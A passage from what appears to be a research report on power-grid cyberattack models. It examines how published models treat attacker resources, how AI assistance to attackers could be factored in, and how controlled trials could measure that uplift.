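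### Grid models without AI

No published grid model appears to include AI-driven coordination. Cho and colleagues trained a neural network as a tool for analysts, not as part of the simulated attack. Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos assume that the attackers have unlimited resources in their largest simulated attack. Myrén and colleagues also assume that attackers already control the devices they use, but they explain how attackers might gain that control. One intrusion at an aggregator, a company that remotely manages hundreds or thousands of batteries and other devices, could give attackers all of those devices, which would be a common-mode failure even without AI.

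If a model already assumes unlimited resources, AI can't make its worst case larger, only make the assumption easier to believe. If a model limits the attackers, an analyst could account for AI by changing that limit. In the model by Arguello and colleagues, the analyst could allow the attackers 40 intrusions instead of four and see how much more demand they could cut off. In the probabilistic model by Sundar, Coffrin and colleagues, the analyst could include an AI model's ability as a factor that raises or lowers the chance of success at every site together.

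Analysts would need measurements to choose those numbers. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial with a suitable design, in which researchers set cybersecurity challenges for 157 participants and gave half of them access to AI tools. A similar trial on isolated copies of several utilities' control systems could measure how much engineering time AI saves at each site, and whether AI succeeds and fails at the same sites as people do.
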